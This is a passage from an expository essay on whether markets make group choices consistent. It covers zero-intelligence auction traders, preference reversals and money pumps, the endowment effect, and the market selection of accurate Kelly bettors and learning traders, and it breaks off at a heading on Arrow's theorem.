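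They published the result as Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. Their market is a double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices at any time. Only the highest bid and the lowest asking price stand, and a trade happens when they meet or cross. Each buyer has a private value for a unit, and each seller has a private cost. The experiment compared three kinds of trader:

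- Human traders, mostly business students.
- Random programs without a budget rule, which could name any price up to a maximum, such as $200.
- Random programs with a budget rule. Buyers chose a price between zero and their value, and sellers chose one between their cost and the maximum, so nobody could trade at a loss.

None of the programs remembered or learned anything. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, which is traders' total gains as a percentage of the maximum possible. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces their figures for five markets with different values and costs.

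| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no budget rule | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Random, with budget rule | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Humans | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

With the rule, the random programs averaged 98.7%, slightly more than the humans' 97.6%. Without it they averaged 78.3%.

The budget rule alone can't explain this. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example with five buyers, who value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers, whose costs are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is largest, at 15, when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. But if the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on down the list, all five pairs trade without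 a loss and the total gain is only 5.

The auction makes this bad matching unlikely. A buyer who can bid anything up to 10 will usually outbid one who can't go above 2, and only the highest bid stands. The buyers who can bid the most and the sellers who can accept the least therefore tend to trade with each other early and leave. Sometimes, though, a buyer who shouldn't trade at all gets a trade first. Gode and Sunder calculated that efficiency could fall to about 80% in a simple market with one worthwhile trade and an unlimited number of such buyers.

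### Do the prices converge?

Gode and Sunder's second, weaker claim was that prices in the markets with the budget rule moved towards equilibrium during each trading period, as they reported. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that the average price can be well away from equilibrium when supply and demand are not mirror images of each other, and that the gap can be predicted with simple probability.

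Suppose, as an extreme case, that every seller has a cost of $50 and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to $50. But a random seller picks any price between $50 and $200, and no deal can happen below $50, so the average price has to be above $50. Gode and Sunder's markets were symmetrical enough for the errors on the two sides to roughly cancel.

Cliff and Bruten proposed a slightly cleverer program, which raises its profit margin when recent deals suggest it could get more and lowers it when rivals undercut it. Its prices were much closer to those of human traders. *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) cites one later analysis that found a mistake in Cliff and Bruten's mathematics and another that sided with Gode and Sunder.

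However, the case of identical sellers doesn't depend on the disputed mathematics, and measured prices are also evidence against convergence. Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* compared 150 simulated periods of random trading with periods of human trading. Prices varied more in the random trading, where the median standard deviation within a period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people and 1.74 for a program that estimated from past offers which prices others would accept. The random programs' prices narrow as a period goes on, because the traders with the most extreme values and costs leave first. When the next period begins, everyone returns and prices vary as widely as before.

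Cliff (2021) notes in *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* that the random programs' individual profits were also further from their equilibrium levels than human traders' profits were. A market can therefore achieve almost all the available gains while dividing them among its members largely by luck.

### What the budget rule assumes

Gode and Sunder treated the budget rule as discipline that the market imposes on traders who can't pay their debts. Gjerstad and Shachat object that no market could impose it. An auction house can stop people from bidding more money than they have, but it can't stop a rich buyer from paying $90 for something worth $60 to them, because it doesn't know how much they value it. The rule instead describes the traders, who know their own values and refuse to trade at a loss. Tubaro likewise concludes that the traders have more than zero intelligence,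 and Sunder now writes that they need "the judgment to avoid losses".

That is still far less than maximising utility, and it is close to the veto rule. In 1975 Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter had already proved a more general result, which Gjerstad and Shachat describe. Under weak conditions, people who propose trades at random and accept only those that don't make them worse off eventually reach a state where no Pareto improvement is possible. Unlike John and David with their pizzas, these people can combine their proposals, so a trade that hurts one member can go through together with one that makes up for it.

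This kind of efficiency doesn't give the market a ranking of its own. The laboratory markets seem to have one because their traders care only about money. A unit is worth the same to a buyer however rich they are, and everyone would keep an extra dollar as cash, so Gorman's condition holds and there is a single total for the market to maximise. If the random bidders had Alice's and Bob's tastes for peppers and mushrooms, they would still trade until no further trade could help them both. But they could stop at many different points, and where they stopped would depend on whose lucky offers came first, as would what the market would then accept from an outsider.

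## Does trading make people's own choices more consistent?

People can learn from their trades, unlike the random programs that did well in Gode and Sunder's auctions. If people learn from bad trades to choose consistently, a market could become more orderly without any contract. Economists have mostly tested this with an inconsistency that appears repeatedly in experiments.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

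Two bets each have 36 equally likely results. The safer bet wins $4 in 35 cases and loses $1 in the other. The long shot wins $16 in 11 cases and loses $1.50 in the other 25. On average they are worth almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safer bet but, when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, name a higher price for the long shot. Psychologists call this preference reversal.

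Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) reported three experiments on preference reversal in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. When the bets were for real money, participants chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher in 32% of cases, according to Braga's *Preference Reversal* (2003). They made the opposite reversal in only 5%, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment in 1979, hoping to discredit it, but found the same pattern.

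Someone who chooses a safer bet over a long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $5, is easy to exploit. A dealer can sell them the long shot for $5, swap it for the safer bet, which they prefer, and then buy the safer bet back for $3. After these trades, the person has neither bet and is $2 poorer.

They seem to have cyclic preferences, since they prefer the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to $4, and $4 to the safer bet. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman checked this by also having people choose between each bet and a sum of money. Where the sum lay between a person's two prices, only 10% of the reversals were cycles. In 66%, the person preferred the money to either bet, even though they had priced the long shot above that sum. Most people's choices were therefore consistent with each other but not with their prices. According to Lichtenstein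 and Slovic, people set a price by starting from the prize and subtracting too little for the chance of not winning it, which inflates the price of the long shot most.

### What people learn from a money pump

In 1985 Joyce Berg and two colleagues had participants judge six pairs of bets twice. After the first round, the experimenters ran a money pump on one group, using trades to take real money from participants whose judgments were inconsistent. That group's average number of preference reversals fell from 2.42 per person to 1.60. In a group that the experimenters did not pump, the average fell only from 1.89 to 1.68.

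In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made the consequences of inconsistency more obvious to participants. Each of their 83 participants chose between two bets and named a fair price for each. If the answers were inconsistent, the experimenters took real money from the participant through trades that exploited the inconsistency, then asked again. They repeated this until the answers matched, then moved on to another pair. The 29 people who reversed on the first pair stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds of these trades. The table, calculated from the counts in Braga's review, shows how many people reversed when they first saw each pair.

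| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| People not yet pumped | 29 of 83 | 11 of 54 | 6 of 43 |
| People already pumped | – | 5 of 29 | 1 of 40 |

Overall, the share of people who reversed fell from 35% to 8%. By the third pair, those who had lost money were more consistent than those who had never made a mistake, so they probably learned from the pump itself.

But participants may not have learned which bets they preferred. Nobody in this experiment played the bets, so participants could escape the pump by making their prices match their choices, regardless of which bet they preferred. Braga therefore doubts that we can learn much about ordinary markets from the result.

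The lesson carries over to other decisions. In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that people who had learned to be consistent under market-like discipline also became more consistent in hypothetical choices that nobody could exploit, including lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mostly stopped reversing their preferences by lowering their prices for long shots. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman had attributed most of the error to overpricing these bets.

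People may not even need to lose money to learn to avoid this mistake. Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren reported in 2007 that explaining the pump with made-up examples had similar effects. A group could therefore teach its members at little cost. People seldom get such a clear lesson in markets. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden point out in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (2007) that most people meet an obvious money pump only in confidence tricks. Professional dealers do exploit inconsistent prices, but consumers feel the effects only indirectly.

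### Experienced traders

People often demand more to give up something than they would have paid to get it. This is the endowment effect, and it can stop them from making trades that would benefit them. In 2003 the economist John List tested for it at a sports card show. He gave each of 148 people one of two souvenirs at random and offered to swap it for the other. About half the people should have received the souvenir they liked less and wanted to swap, whichever one was more popular. About 45% of the 74 professional dealers swapped, but only about 23% of the 74 other visitors did. Visitors who traded often behaved much like the dealers.

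Trading may have eliminated the endowment effect in dealers, or people without it may be more likely to become dealers. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to get people to trade. List and Millimet (2005), in *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, tried to do this with more than 380 people aged 6 to 18, though not everyone complied. They tested whether each person's choices at different prices could all come from one ranking of the goods. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, reported considerable evidence that market experience makes people more rational.

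It is less clear what experienced traders have learned. *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* distinguishes being unsure which good you want from being unsure about trading itself. In its experiment, people who had to give away what they held in a series of exchanges no longer showed the endowment effect in a later test. So List's dealers may have been more comfortable with trading than the other visitors, without knowing their own tastes any better.

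### Discovering a preference or absorbing a price

Plott proposed in 1996 that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to act on them. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, inconsistent choices are mistakes due to inexperience, and markets help to correct them.

However, a market corrects only the errors that cost traders money. Suppose a buyer values a bet at £3 but carelessly bids £5 in an auction where all winners pay the same price. If that price is £4, the buyer overpays and has a reason to bid less next time. If it is £2, the buyer gets a bargain, and if it is £6, the buyer gets nothing, so neither result exposes the mistake. Loomes and colleagues conclude that this kind of correction should work best on the traders whose bids determine the price. Market prices could then become consistent even while many traders continue to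 make errors.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden describe a rival explanation, the shaping hypothesis, in an earlier paper, *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003). According to this hypothesis, people who are unsure what something is worth to them adjust their valuations towards the prices they see. Their choices may become more consistent, but different past prices would have given them different preferences.

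An experiment that James Cox and Grether published in 1996 fits both explanations. People in groups of five competed to sell each bet in five auctions. Among those who chose the safer bet, the share who priced the long shot higher fell from 75% in the first auction to 28% in the fifth. Plott took this as evidence of discovery. But the winning seller in each auction received the second-lowest asking price, so everyone kept seeing a low price. If people drifted towards it, their asking prices for long shots would fall most, because those varied most at first. The share of people who chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher also rose from 8% to 33%, which is hard to explain if people were just discovering what they wanted.

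Loomes and colleagues removed this bias in 2007 by setting the price at the median bid, so that valuations drifting towards the price would not systematically fall or rise. They had 175 students buy and sell two bets over six rounds. One bet offered a 19% chance of £18 and the other an 81% chance of £4. At the end, each student chose between the bets.

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average selling price minus buying price, long shot | £1.46 | £0.53 |
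| Average selling price minus buying price, safer bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Chose safer bet, higher selling price for long shot | 49 students | 42 students |
| Chose long shot, higher selling price for safer bet | 10 students | 19 students |
| Chose safer bet, higher buying price for long shot | 39 students | 41 students |
| Chose long shot, higher buying price for safer bet | 10 students | 12 students |

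Trading closed much of the gap between buying and selling prices but did not reduce the total number of preference reversals. Even among the students whose selling prices for both bets were close to the market price in the last round, 17 made the usual reversal and 5 the opposite one. The economists suggest that the gap shrank partly because people who ask high and bid low, as they would when haggling, learn that this doesn't work in an auction. But people can't learn from the auction that they have focused too much on an £18 prize.

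More trading can create a new inconsistency. In *Market Experience Eliminates Some Anomalies*, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2006) found that moderate trading removed the usual reversal, but people who kept trading began to show the opposite one. They tended to lower their bids after bad results and showed little sign of following market prices. If people already know a bet's odds, one loss gives them no reason to think the bet is worse, though it may remind them how unpleasant losing is.

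The best evidence for shaping comes from a less familiar good. In *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, Tufano (2008) paid people to drink a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet energy drink. He divided 200 participants at random into 32 small markets, gave everyone a taste, and asked them six times how much money they would want to drink another 60 ml. The median answer set the price. Because the groups were random, the average answer should have stayed about the same across markets if people were discovering their own tastes.

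Instead, answers in different markets diverged. In the first period, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in people's answers, about what chance alone would produce. By the sixth, they accounted for 57%. Variation within markets fell by about half, so members of the same market agreed more, but the answers they converged on depended on which market they had happened to join. This is a new kind of path dependence for a group, because the history of prices changed the members' preferences as well as their wealth.

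Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had named this combination of order and accident "coherent arbitrariness" in 2003. They asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, to say whether they would pay that price for each of several products, and then to state the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one. Their preferences looked sensible when judged only by how they ranked the products, but the amounts they would pay were arbitrary.

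In other experiments, the three researchers found that arbitrary starting values still affected people's valuations after repeated trading. But the effect is not reliable. Tufano used a similar manipulation, with starting prices between 5p and £1.25, and found no significant effect. In 2014, Tufano, Zacharias Maniadis and List repeated one of the original experiments and found a much weaker effect. Market prices may influence people's valuations more than arbitrary numbers do, because people can take prices as evidence of what others think a thing is worth.

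### When a few mistaken members move the rest

Even if trading leaves some people inconsistent, their mistakes may have little effect on the group, depending on how everyone else responds. John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman showed in 1985 that careless members have a disproportionate effect when others gain by matching them. Economists call such choices strategic complements. Prices are often complements, because a shop can charge more when its rivals do. Haltiwanger and Waldman also showed that careful members have a disproportionate effect when people gain by doing the opposite of what others do. These choices are called strategic substitutes. Farmers' planting decisions are often substitutes, because a large harvest elsewhere lowers the price and makes planting less worthwhile.

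Suppose each member of a large group should choose 100 if everyone else does, but a fifth of them always choose 110 by mistake. The careful members know this and respond to the group's average. For every 1 that the average is above 100, they choose 0.9 above 100 if they follow the average, or 0.9 below 100 if they move against it.

| Careful members' response | Careful members choose | Group's average |
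|---|---|---|
| Ignore the others | 100.0 | 102.0 |
| Match the others | 106.4 | 107.1 |
| Do the opposite | 99.0 | 101.2 |

We can find these averages by writing A for the average error and b for the careful members' response, which is 0.9 when they match and −0.9 when they do the opposite. Then

A = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × bA, so A = 2/(1 − 0.8b).

When the careful members match, they react to the mistake and then to each other's reactions, so a fifth of the group moves the average almost three quarters of the way to 110. The careful members aren't being irrational, because one who chose 100 would do worse, just as a shop might lose money by charging the right price before its rivals did.

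Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran reviewed evidence for this in 2005 and later tested it directly. In their experiments, people set prices for imaginary firms, and an announced change in the money supply meant that all prices should fall at once. Prices fell slowly when each firm gained by staying close to the others' average price, and almost immediately when each firm gained by moving its price in the opposite direction from that average.

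Shaping makes people behave like the matchers in the table even when they gain nothing by it. Tufano's participants had no reason to want the same payment as their neighbours for drinking vinegar, but their answers converged anyway. In a financial market, a buyer who plans to resell soon has a reason to match, because the profit depends on how much the next buyer will pay. A trader who can bet against an overpriced share has the opposite incentive. That trader's sales push the price back down, and if it falls, the people who overvalued the share lose money to the trader whether or not they learn anything.

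## Do traders with wrong beliefs lose their influence over time?

A trader who keeps overpaying loses money to those who don't, and a trader with less money has less effect on the next price. Prices could therefore become more accurate even if no trader learned anything. Economists call this market selection.

Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms don't need to know how to maximise profit, because those that happen to make profits survive and those that make losses disappear. Survivors only have to beat their actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race in which everyone is loafing. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists may assume firms maximise profit because those that don't tend to lose resources. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote Paul Cootner's 1964 version of the argument for share prices, in which a group that forecasts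 better than average accumulates wealth, so its forecasts count for more in the price. Economists often credit this version to Friedman, but Blume and Easley (2006) say in *The Market Organism* that this is wrong.

### Betting in proportion to belief

Suppose Ann and Bob bet repeatedly on a coin. Before each toss they can buy heads tickets, which pay $1 if the coin lands heads, and tails tickets, which pay $1 if it lands tails. Ann thinks the chance of heads is 0.6 and Bob thinks it is 0.5. Each has $50 and spends all of it, splitting it between heads and tails according to the chances they assign. Ann therefore spends $30 on heads tickets and $20 on tails tickets, while Bob spends $25 on each.

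This is less risky than it sounds, because a heads ticket and a tails ticket together always pay $1. Someone who bets this way maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, and so its long-run growth rate. The rule is named after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. Maximising expected profit is far riskier. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bank offers even money, someone maximising expected profit stakes everything on heads at every toss, and has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten tosses. Under Kelly's rule, they would stake a fifth of their money each time.

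Ann and Bob spend $55 on heads tickets between them. Those tickets must pay out the whole $100 if the coin lands heads, so there are 100 of them and each costs 55 cents. In general, the price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where pᵢ is trader i's belief and wᵢ is that trader's share of the total wealth. Heads then multiplies trader i's share by pᵢ/p, and tails multiplies it by (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p).

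| | Before the toss | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's wealth | $50.00 | $54.55 | $44.44 |
| Bob's wealth | $50.00 | $45.45 | $55.56 |
| Price of the next heads ticket | 55.0 cents | 55.5 cents | 54.4 cents |

Bayes' rule produces the same numbers. Imagine an onlooker who initially thinks Ann and Bob are equally likely to be right about the coin. After one head, the onlooker's probability that Ann is right should be 0.5 × 0.6/0.55, or 54.5%, which is also Ann's new share of the wealth. The two numbers stay equal after every toss, and the onlooker's forecast for the next toss always equals the price. In this sense "the market is a Bayesian learner" (Blume and Easley 2008, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*), even though neither Ann nor Bob has changed their mind. Critch's cake-dividing robot adjusts the weight it gives each owner by the same rule.

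*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) simulated 100 Kelly bettors with random beliefs about the probability of an event. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those who had put its probability near two thirds.

They also show that the price can never do much worse overall than the best trader, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. A forecast's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Over any number of rounds, the price's total log loss exceeds trader i's by at most ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is the trader's starting share of the wealth. This limit exists because a trader's share grows by a matching factor whenever the price does worse than the trader, and a share can't exceed 1. With 100 equally rich traders, the total gap is at most ln(100), or about 4.6.

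### How fast the gap grows

Relative entropy measures how far a belief is from the true chances. If outcome s has a true chance of qₛ and a trader gives it a probability of bₛ, the trader's relative entropy is the sum over all outcomes of

qₛ ln(qₛ/bₛ).

A trader's relative entropy is zero if their belief is exactly right and positive otherwise. If the true chance of heads is 0.6, Ann, who believes it is 0.6, has a relative entropy of zero, and Bob, who believes it is 0.5, has one of 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020.

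Each head multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's by 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore rises by an average of 0.020 per toss, which is Bob's relative entropy. If they start with equal wealth, the expected logarithm corresponds to Ann being about 7.5 times as rich as Bob after 100 tosses and more than 20,000 times as rich after 500.

Luck matters for a long time, though. Bob still has an 18% chance of being richer than Ann after 100 tosses, and about a 1% chance after 500. Selection is also weaker against small errors. If Bob's belief were 0.55, his error would be half as large, and Ann would pull ahead only a quarter as fast.

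### Who survives when people can bet on everything

Ann and Bob reinvest all their money and have the same attitude to risk. Alvaro Sandroni (2000), and later Blume and Easley in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), studied traders who choose how much to save and differ in how much they dislike risk. They found that in a complete market, traders' survival depends only on how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are. Among equally patient traders, anyone with less accurate beliefs than the most accurate trader eventually loses everything.

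When the chances and beliefs stay fixed, we can combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

ln(discount factor) − relative entropy.

A trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that their consumption falls towards zero. Suppose Ann reinvests 95% of her wealth after each toss and spends the rest, while Bob reinvests 98%. Reinvesting more gains him ln(0.98/0.95), or 0.031 a toss, more than the 0.020 he loses by betting badly. Bob drives Ann out of the market, and the price settles at 0.5 even though she was right.

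If Ann and Bob are equally patient, Bob loses everything through trades he makes willingly. He is certain that heads will settle at about half of all tosses, so he gives no chance to the histories in which they settle at 60%. He therefore sells Ann whatever he would own in those histories in exchange for more in the ones he expects. Heads then settle at 60%, and Bob has nothing left because he has sold everything he would have owned in that case.

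The theorem assumes the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. If they grow or shrink forever, attitudes to risk can matter again, because they affect how traders balance present and later consumption.

### When nobody can bet against the mistake

Bob's ruin also requires a market in which Ann can bet against him. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey gives an example in which traders can't bet against each other. Two traders buy the same asset, which doubles their money every period. One knows this, and the other thinks it triples. Both prefer to save more when they expect a higher return, so the first saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. Both earn the same return on what they save, so the optimist's wealth grows by half each period relative to the other's. If they start with equal wealth, the trader with correct beliefs has less than 2%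 of their combined wealth after ten periods.

The optimist is wrong every time, but no one can profit from this error because there is only one asset. If the traders could also bet on the asset's return, the better-informed trader could win money from the optimist.

Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, show that the problem is general. When a market has fewer assets than possible outcomes, different beliefs can lead to the same trades. Suppose people can bet on whether it will rain but not on how hard. Someone who wrongly expects most rain to come in storms may trade just like someone with correct beliefs, and so survive just as well. Coury and Sciubba prove that for any surviving trader, there are wrong beliefs that would have produced the same trades. In some such markets, a trader with wrong beliefs can survive and influence prices even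 while being less patient than a trader with correct beliefs.

### Traders who learn

Real traders revise their beliefs. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) shows that in a complete market, a trader who eventually learns the truth can still see their share of wealth shrink toward zero if they learn too slowly.

One measure of learning is regret, which is how much worse a learner did than the best fixed strategy chosen with hindsight. Here a strategy is a way of splitting money between tickets, and success is measured by the logarithm of wealth. Two learners in the same market have the same best strategy in hindsight, so the logarithm of their wealth ratio changes by exactly the difference between their regrets. A learner therefore survives only if its regret stays no more than a constant above every rival's.

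Even someone who knows the true chances has some regret. If a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads lands heads 63 times in 100, the best split in hindsight puts 63% on heads. But this regret averages only about ½ for a coin, however many tosses there are.

A Bayesian learner with a finite list of possible chances does almost as well as one who knows the truth, provided the truth is on the list. Suppose the list has three candidates and the learner starts by thinking them equally likely. It then does as well as an investor who divides their money equally between three funds, each of which always bets on one candidate. The fund with the right candidate does as well as anyone could without seeing the future. So the Bayesian always has at least a third of the money it would have had if it had known the truth from the start.

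A no-regret learner doesn't assume that the results come from fixed probabilities. It only ensures that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever happens. With the best such methods, total regret over T rounds grows like ln T, very slowly but without limit. Such a learner vanishes when it trades alongside a Bayesian with the truth on its list. If two no-regret learners both have regret that grows like ln T, but one's regret grows twice as fast as the other's, the learner with the faster-growing regret vanishes.

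For example, suppose a learner starts by treating every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and the coin lands heads exactly 60% of the time. A trader who bet on 0.6 throughout would be about 80 times as rich as this learner after 10,000 tosses, and about 800 times as rich after a million. The learner's forecasts approach 0.6, but its small losses keep adding up.

| Learner | How its regret grows over T rounds |
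|---|---|
| Knows the true chances | Stays within a constant on average |
| Bayesian with the truth on a finite list | Stays within a constant on average |
| No-regret learner, best methods | Like ln T |
| No-regret learner, simpler methods | Like √T |
| Bayesian without the truth on its list | In proportion to T |
| Bayesian with the truth on its list but noisy updates | In proportion to T |

The last two rows show that a Bayesian eventually loses its advantage if the truth is not among its candidates. It settles on the nearest candidate and keeps losing a little every round, so any no-regret learner eventually takes its wealth. A nearly correct candidate can delay this for a long time. By Easley and colleagues' estimates, halving the error makes the Bayesian last about four times as long against a rival with constant regret, and up to sixteen times as long against one whose regret grows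 like √T.

In a simulated market, the true probability was 0.7, and the closest probability the Bayesian trader considered was 0.8. Its no-regret rival had 0.7 among its options. During the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held half of the wealth about half of the time. By the second half of the million-round run, the rival held almost all the wealth almost all the time.

Noisy updates do similar damage. Suppose a Bayesian learner's hypotheses include the true one, but it randomly gives new evidence 1% too much weight in some rounds and 1% too little in others. Overweighting new evidence multiplies the weight of all older evidence by 0.99, and underweighting it multiplies that weight by 1.01. One round of each leaves old evidence with 0.9999 of its former weight, so after 100,000 rounds the earliest evidence typically has less than 1% of the weight it should. The learner's beliefs never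 settle because they keep responding to chance variation in recent evidence. Its average loss per round is very small but never shrinks to zero.

Easley and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is for cases where the true chances sometimes switch from one candidate on the list to another. After each update in round t, the learner adds 1/t² to the weight of every candidate and rescales the weights. Suppose the candidates are 0.6 and 0.4, and the coin switches from the first to the second after 10,000 tosses. By then, an ordinary Bayesian is so sure of 0.6 that it typically needs another 10,000 tosses to become undecided. With the added weights, about 230 should be enough. The learner's regret probably stays below a constant if the chances never change, and grows only like ln T if they change a few times.

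The second remedy is for a list that may not contain the truth. The learner bets as a Bayesian but also tracks how a no-regret method would have done. If the Bayesian falls behind by more than a threshold that grows roughly like √t, the learner switches permanently to the no-regret method. It will almost certainly never switch if the truth is on the list. Otherwise, the switch keeps regret from growing in proportion to time, though the learner's share of wealth would still shrink toward zero against a rival who knew the truth.

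All of this depends on wealth compounding. In a market where learners earn a separate payment each round and past losses don't limit later bets, a slow learner can keep earning indefinitely.

### What the market loses by picking a winner

Selection can make a price less accurate when traders' errors cancel out. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.6, Bob believes 0.5 and Carol believes 0.7. If they are equally rich, the price is exactly 0.6. But Carol's relative entropy is 0.023 and Bob's is 0.020, so Bob eventually takes all of Carol's money and the price goes to 0.5. These values are so close that this may take tens of thousands of tosses, and until then luck moves the price back and forth between 0.5 and 0.7.

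If the true chance of heads were 0.5 and the two traders believed it was 0.4 and 0.6, neither would gain a permanent lead. Ten more heads than tails would make the second trader about 58 times as rich as the first and push the price above 0.59, but a long enough run of tails would reverse this. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley show that when two equally fit traders both survive, the price comes arbitrarily close to each one's belief again and again, so the group's forecast depends on which trader has been lucky recently.

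Dindo and Massari (2019), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*, argue that a market which selects its most accurate trader loses the benefit of averaging opposite errors. They argue that traders can prevent this by putting some trust in the price. Suppose Bob and Carol each form a belief that is 80% the current price and 20% their own opinion. When Carol owns almost everything, the price is near 0.7 and Bob's belief is near 0.66, which is closer to the truth than hers, so he tends to gain wealth. When Bob owns almost everything, the price is near 0.5 and Carol's belief is near 0.54, so she tends to gain wealth. Neither loses all their wealth, and the price stays more accurate on average than either of their opinions. The more they trust the price, the closer it gets to the truth, as long as they still give their own opinions some weight.

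People may give weight to the market price without meaning to. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a cautious trader who stakes only a fifth of what Kelly's rule recommends makes the same bets as a full Kelly bettor who gives 80% weight to the price and 20% to their own belief. But in their simulation of 100 such cautious traders, the price kept reacting to recent results long after the observed frequency had settled down.

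### How long wrong beliefs can last

In 1990 and 1991, Bradford De Long and three colleagues argued that noise traders, who trade on worthless information, can earn higher average returns than informed traders because they take more risk. De Long and his colleagues accepted that any particular noise trader's share of wealth will probably shrink, but thought that a lucky few could get rich fast enough to increase the group's total share.

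In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley object that this works only with an infinite number of traders. For example, suppose 2,000 people start with $1 each, and each has a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. On every toss, 1,000 gamblers bet all their money on heads at even odds, and 1,000 careful bettors bet a fifth of theirs. After ten tosses, about six gamblers have any money left, but each of them has $1,024. On average, the gamblers then have about $6,200 in total and the careful bettors about $1,500. After 30 tosses, the chance that even one gambler has any money is only about 1 in 4,500. A larger group of gamblers would last longer, but any finite group will eventually go broke.

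The 1990 model kept the number of noise traders fixed, so it couldn't show whether they would survive. But a real market might resemble the model if newcomers replace the noise traders who lose their money.

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, show that survival and influence on prices are separate, and that irrational traders can affect prices significantly even when their wealth is negligible. Rare events give some idea of how. Suppose Bob has 1% of the wealth and Ann has the rest, and someone offers a ticket that pays only if the next 20 tosses are all tails. Bob thinks this is 87 times as likely as Ann does, so his 1% raises the ticket's price by 86%. He changes the price of a ticket for the next toss by only a tenth of a cent.

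Selection may also be too slow to matter. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) models investors who are wrong about how fast the economy grows. They can't survive in the long run if everyone has the same preferences, but with realistic numbers, selection is "excessively slow". If investors' preferences differ even slightly, one whose beliefs stay far from the truth may come to dominate. If Ann and Bob's coin were tossed once a year, Ann would need about a century to become 7.5 times as rich as Bob, and many traders won't be in the market that long.

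### Accurate forecasts in the service of any goal

Selection favors traders who predict accurately, whatever they value. If pepper-loving Alice forecasts better than mushroom-loving Bob, their market will come to hold more peppers, and if Bob forecasts better, it will hold more mushrooms. Either way, the market's choices become more consistent because one person's tastes outweigh the other's. This happens without either of them learning which food is better or anyone asking what the loser wants.

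Selection also rewards saving, so it favors some values over others. If a miser and a saint make the same forecasts and reinvest the same share of their wealth, their wealth will grow at the same rate. But if the saint gives away 5% of her wealth after every toss and the miser reinvests everything, her wealth will shrink relative to his, even if she shares Ann's beliefs and he shares Bob's.

The losers' bets may be bad for them even though they chose them. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes two people who share a fixed total and disagree about which of two events will happen. One thinks the first event has a 60% chance, and the other thinks 40%. They bet until each gets 60% of the total if the event they expect happens and 40% if it doesn't. Both dislike risk, so if the first event's true chance is between about 45% and 55%, both would do better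 on the true odds with half of the total for certain.

Blume and colleagues also prove that if people are equally patient, an outcome that lets anyone's consumption fall towards zero can't be Pareto optimal, judged by the true chances. They therefore consider limits on trade, such as borrowing limits and transaction costs, and find cases where these would help. Whoever sets the limits won't know the true chances either, so Blume and colleagues look for rules that do better than a complete market over a wide range of possible chances. A rule that protected Bob's wealth would also preserve his influence on the price, so the market's forecasts could stay wrong for longer.

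## Can discussion or repeated voting make majority choices consistent?

Traders who judge badly lose influence in a market, but a committee member usually keeps one vote however often they are wrong. If votes stay equal, a committee can become more consistent only by changing how it counts them or what its members prefer. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of counting votes produces consistent choices for every set of preferences unless the committee gives up a property it would probably want to keep.

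### Arrow's theorem

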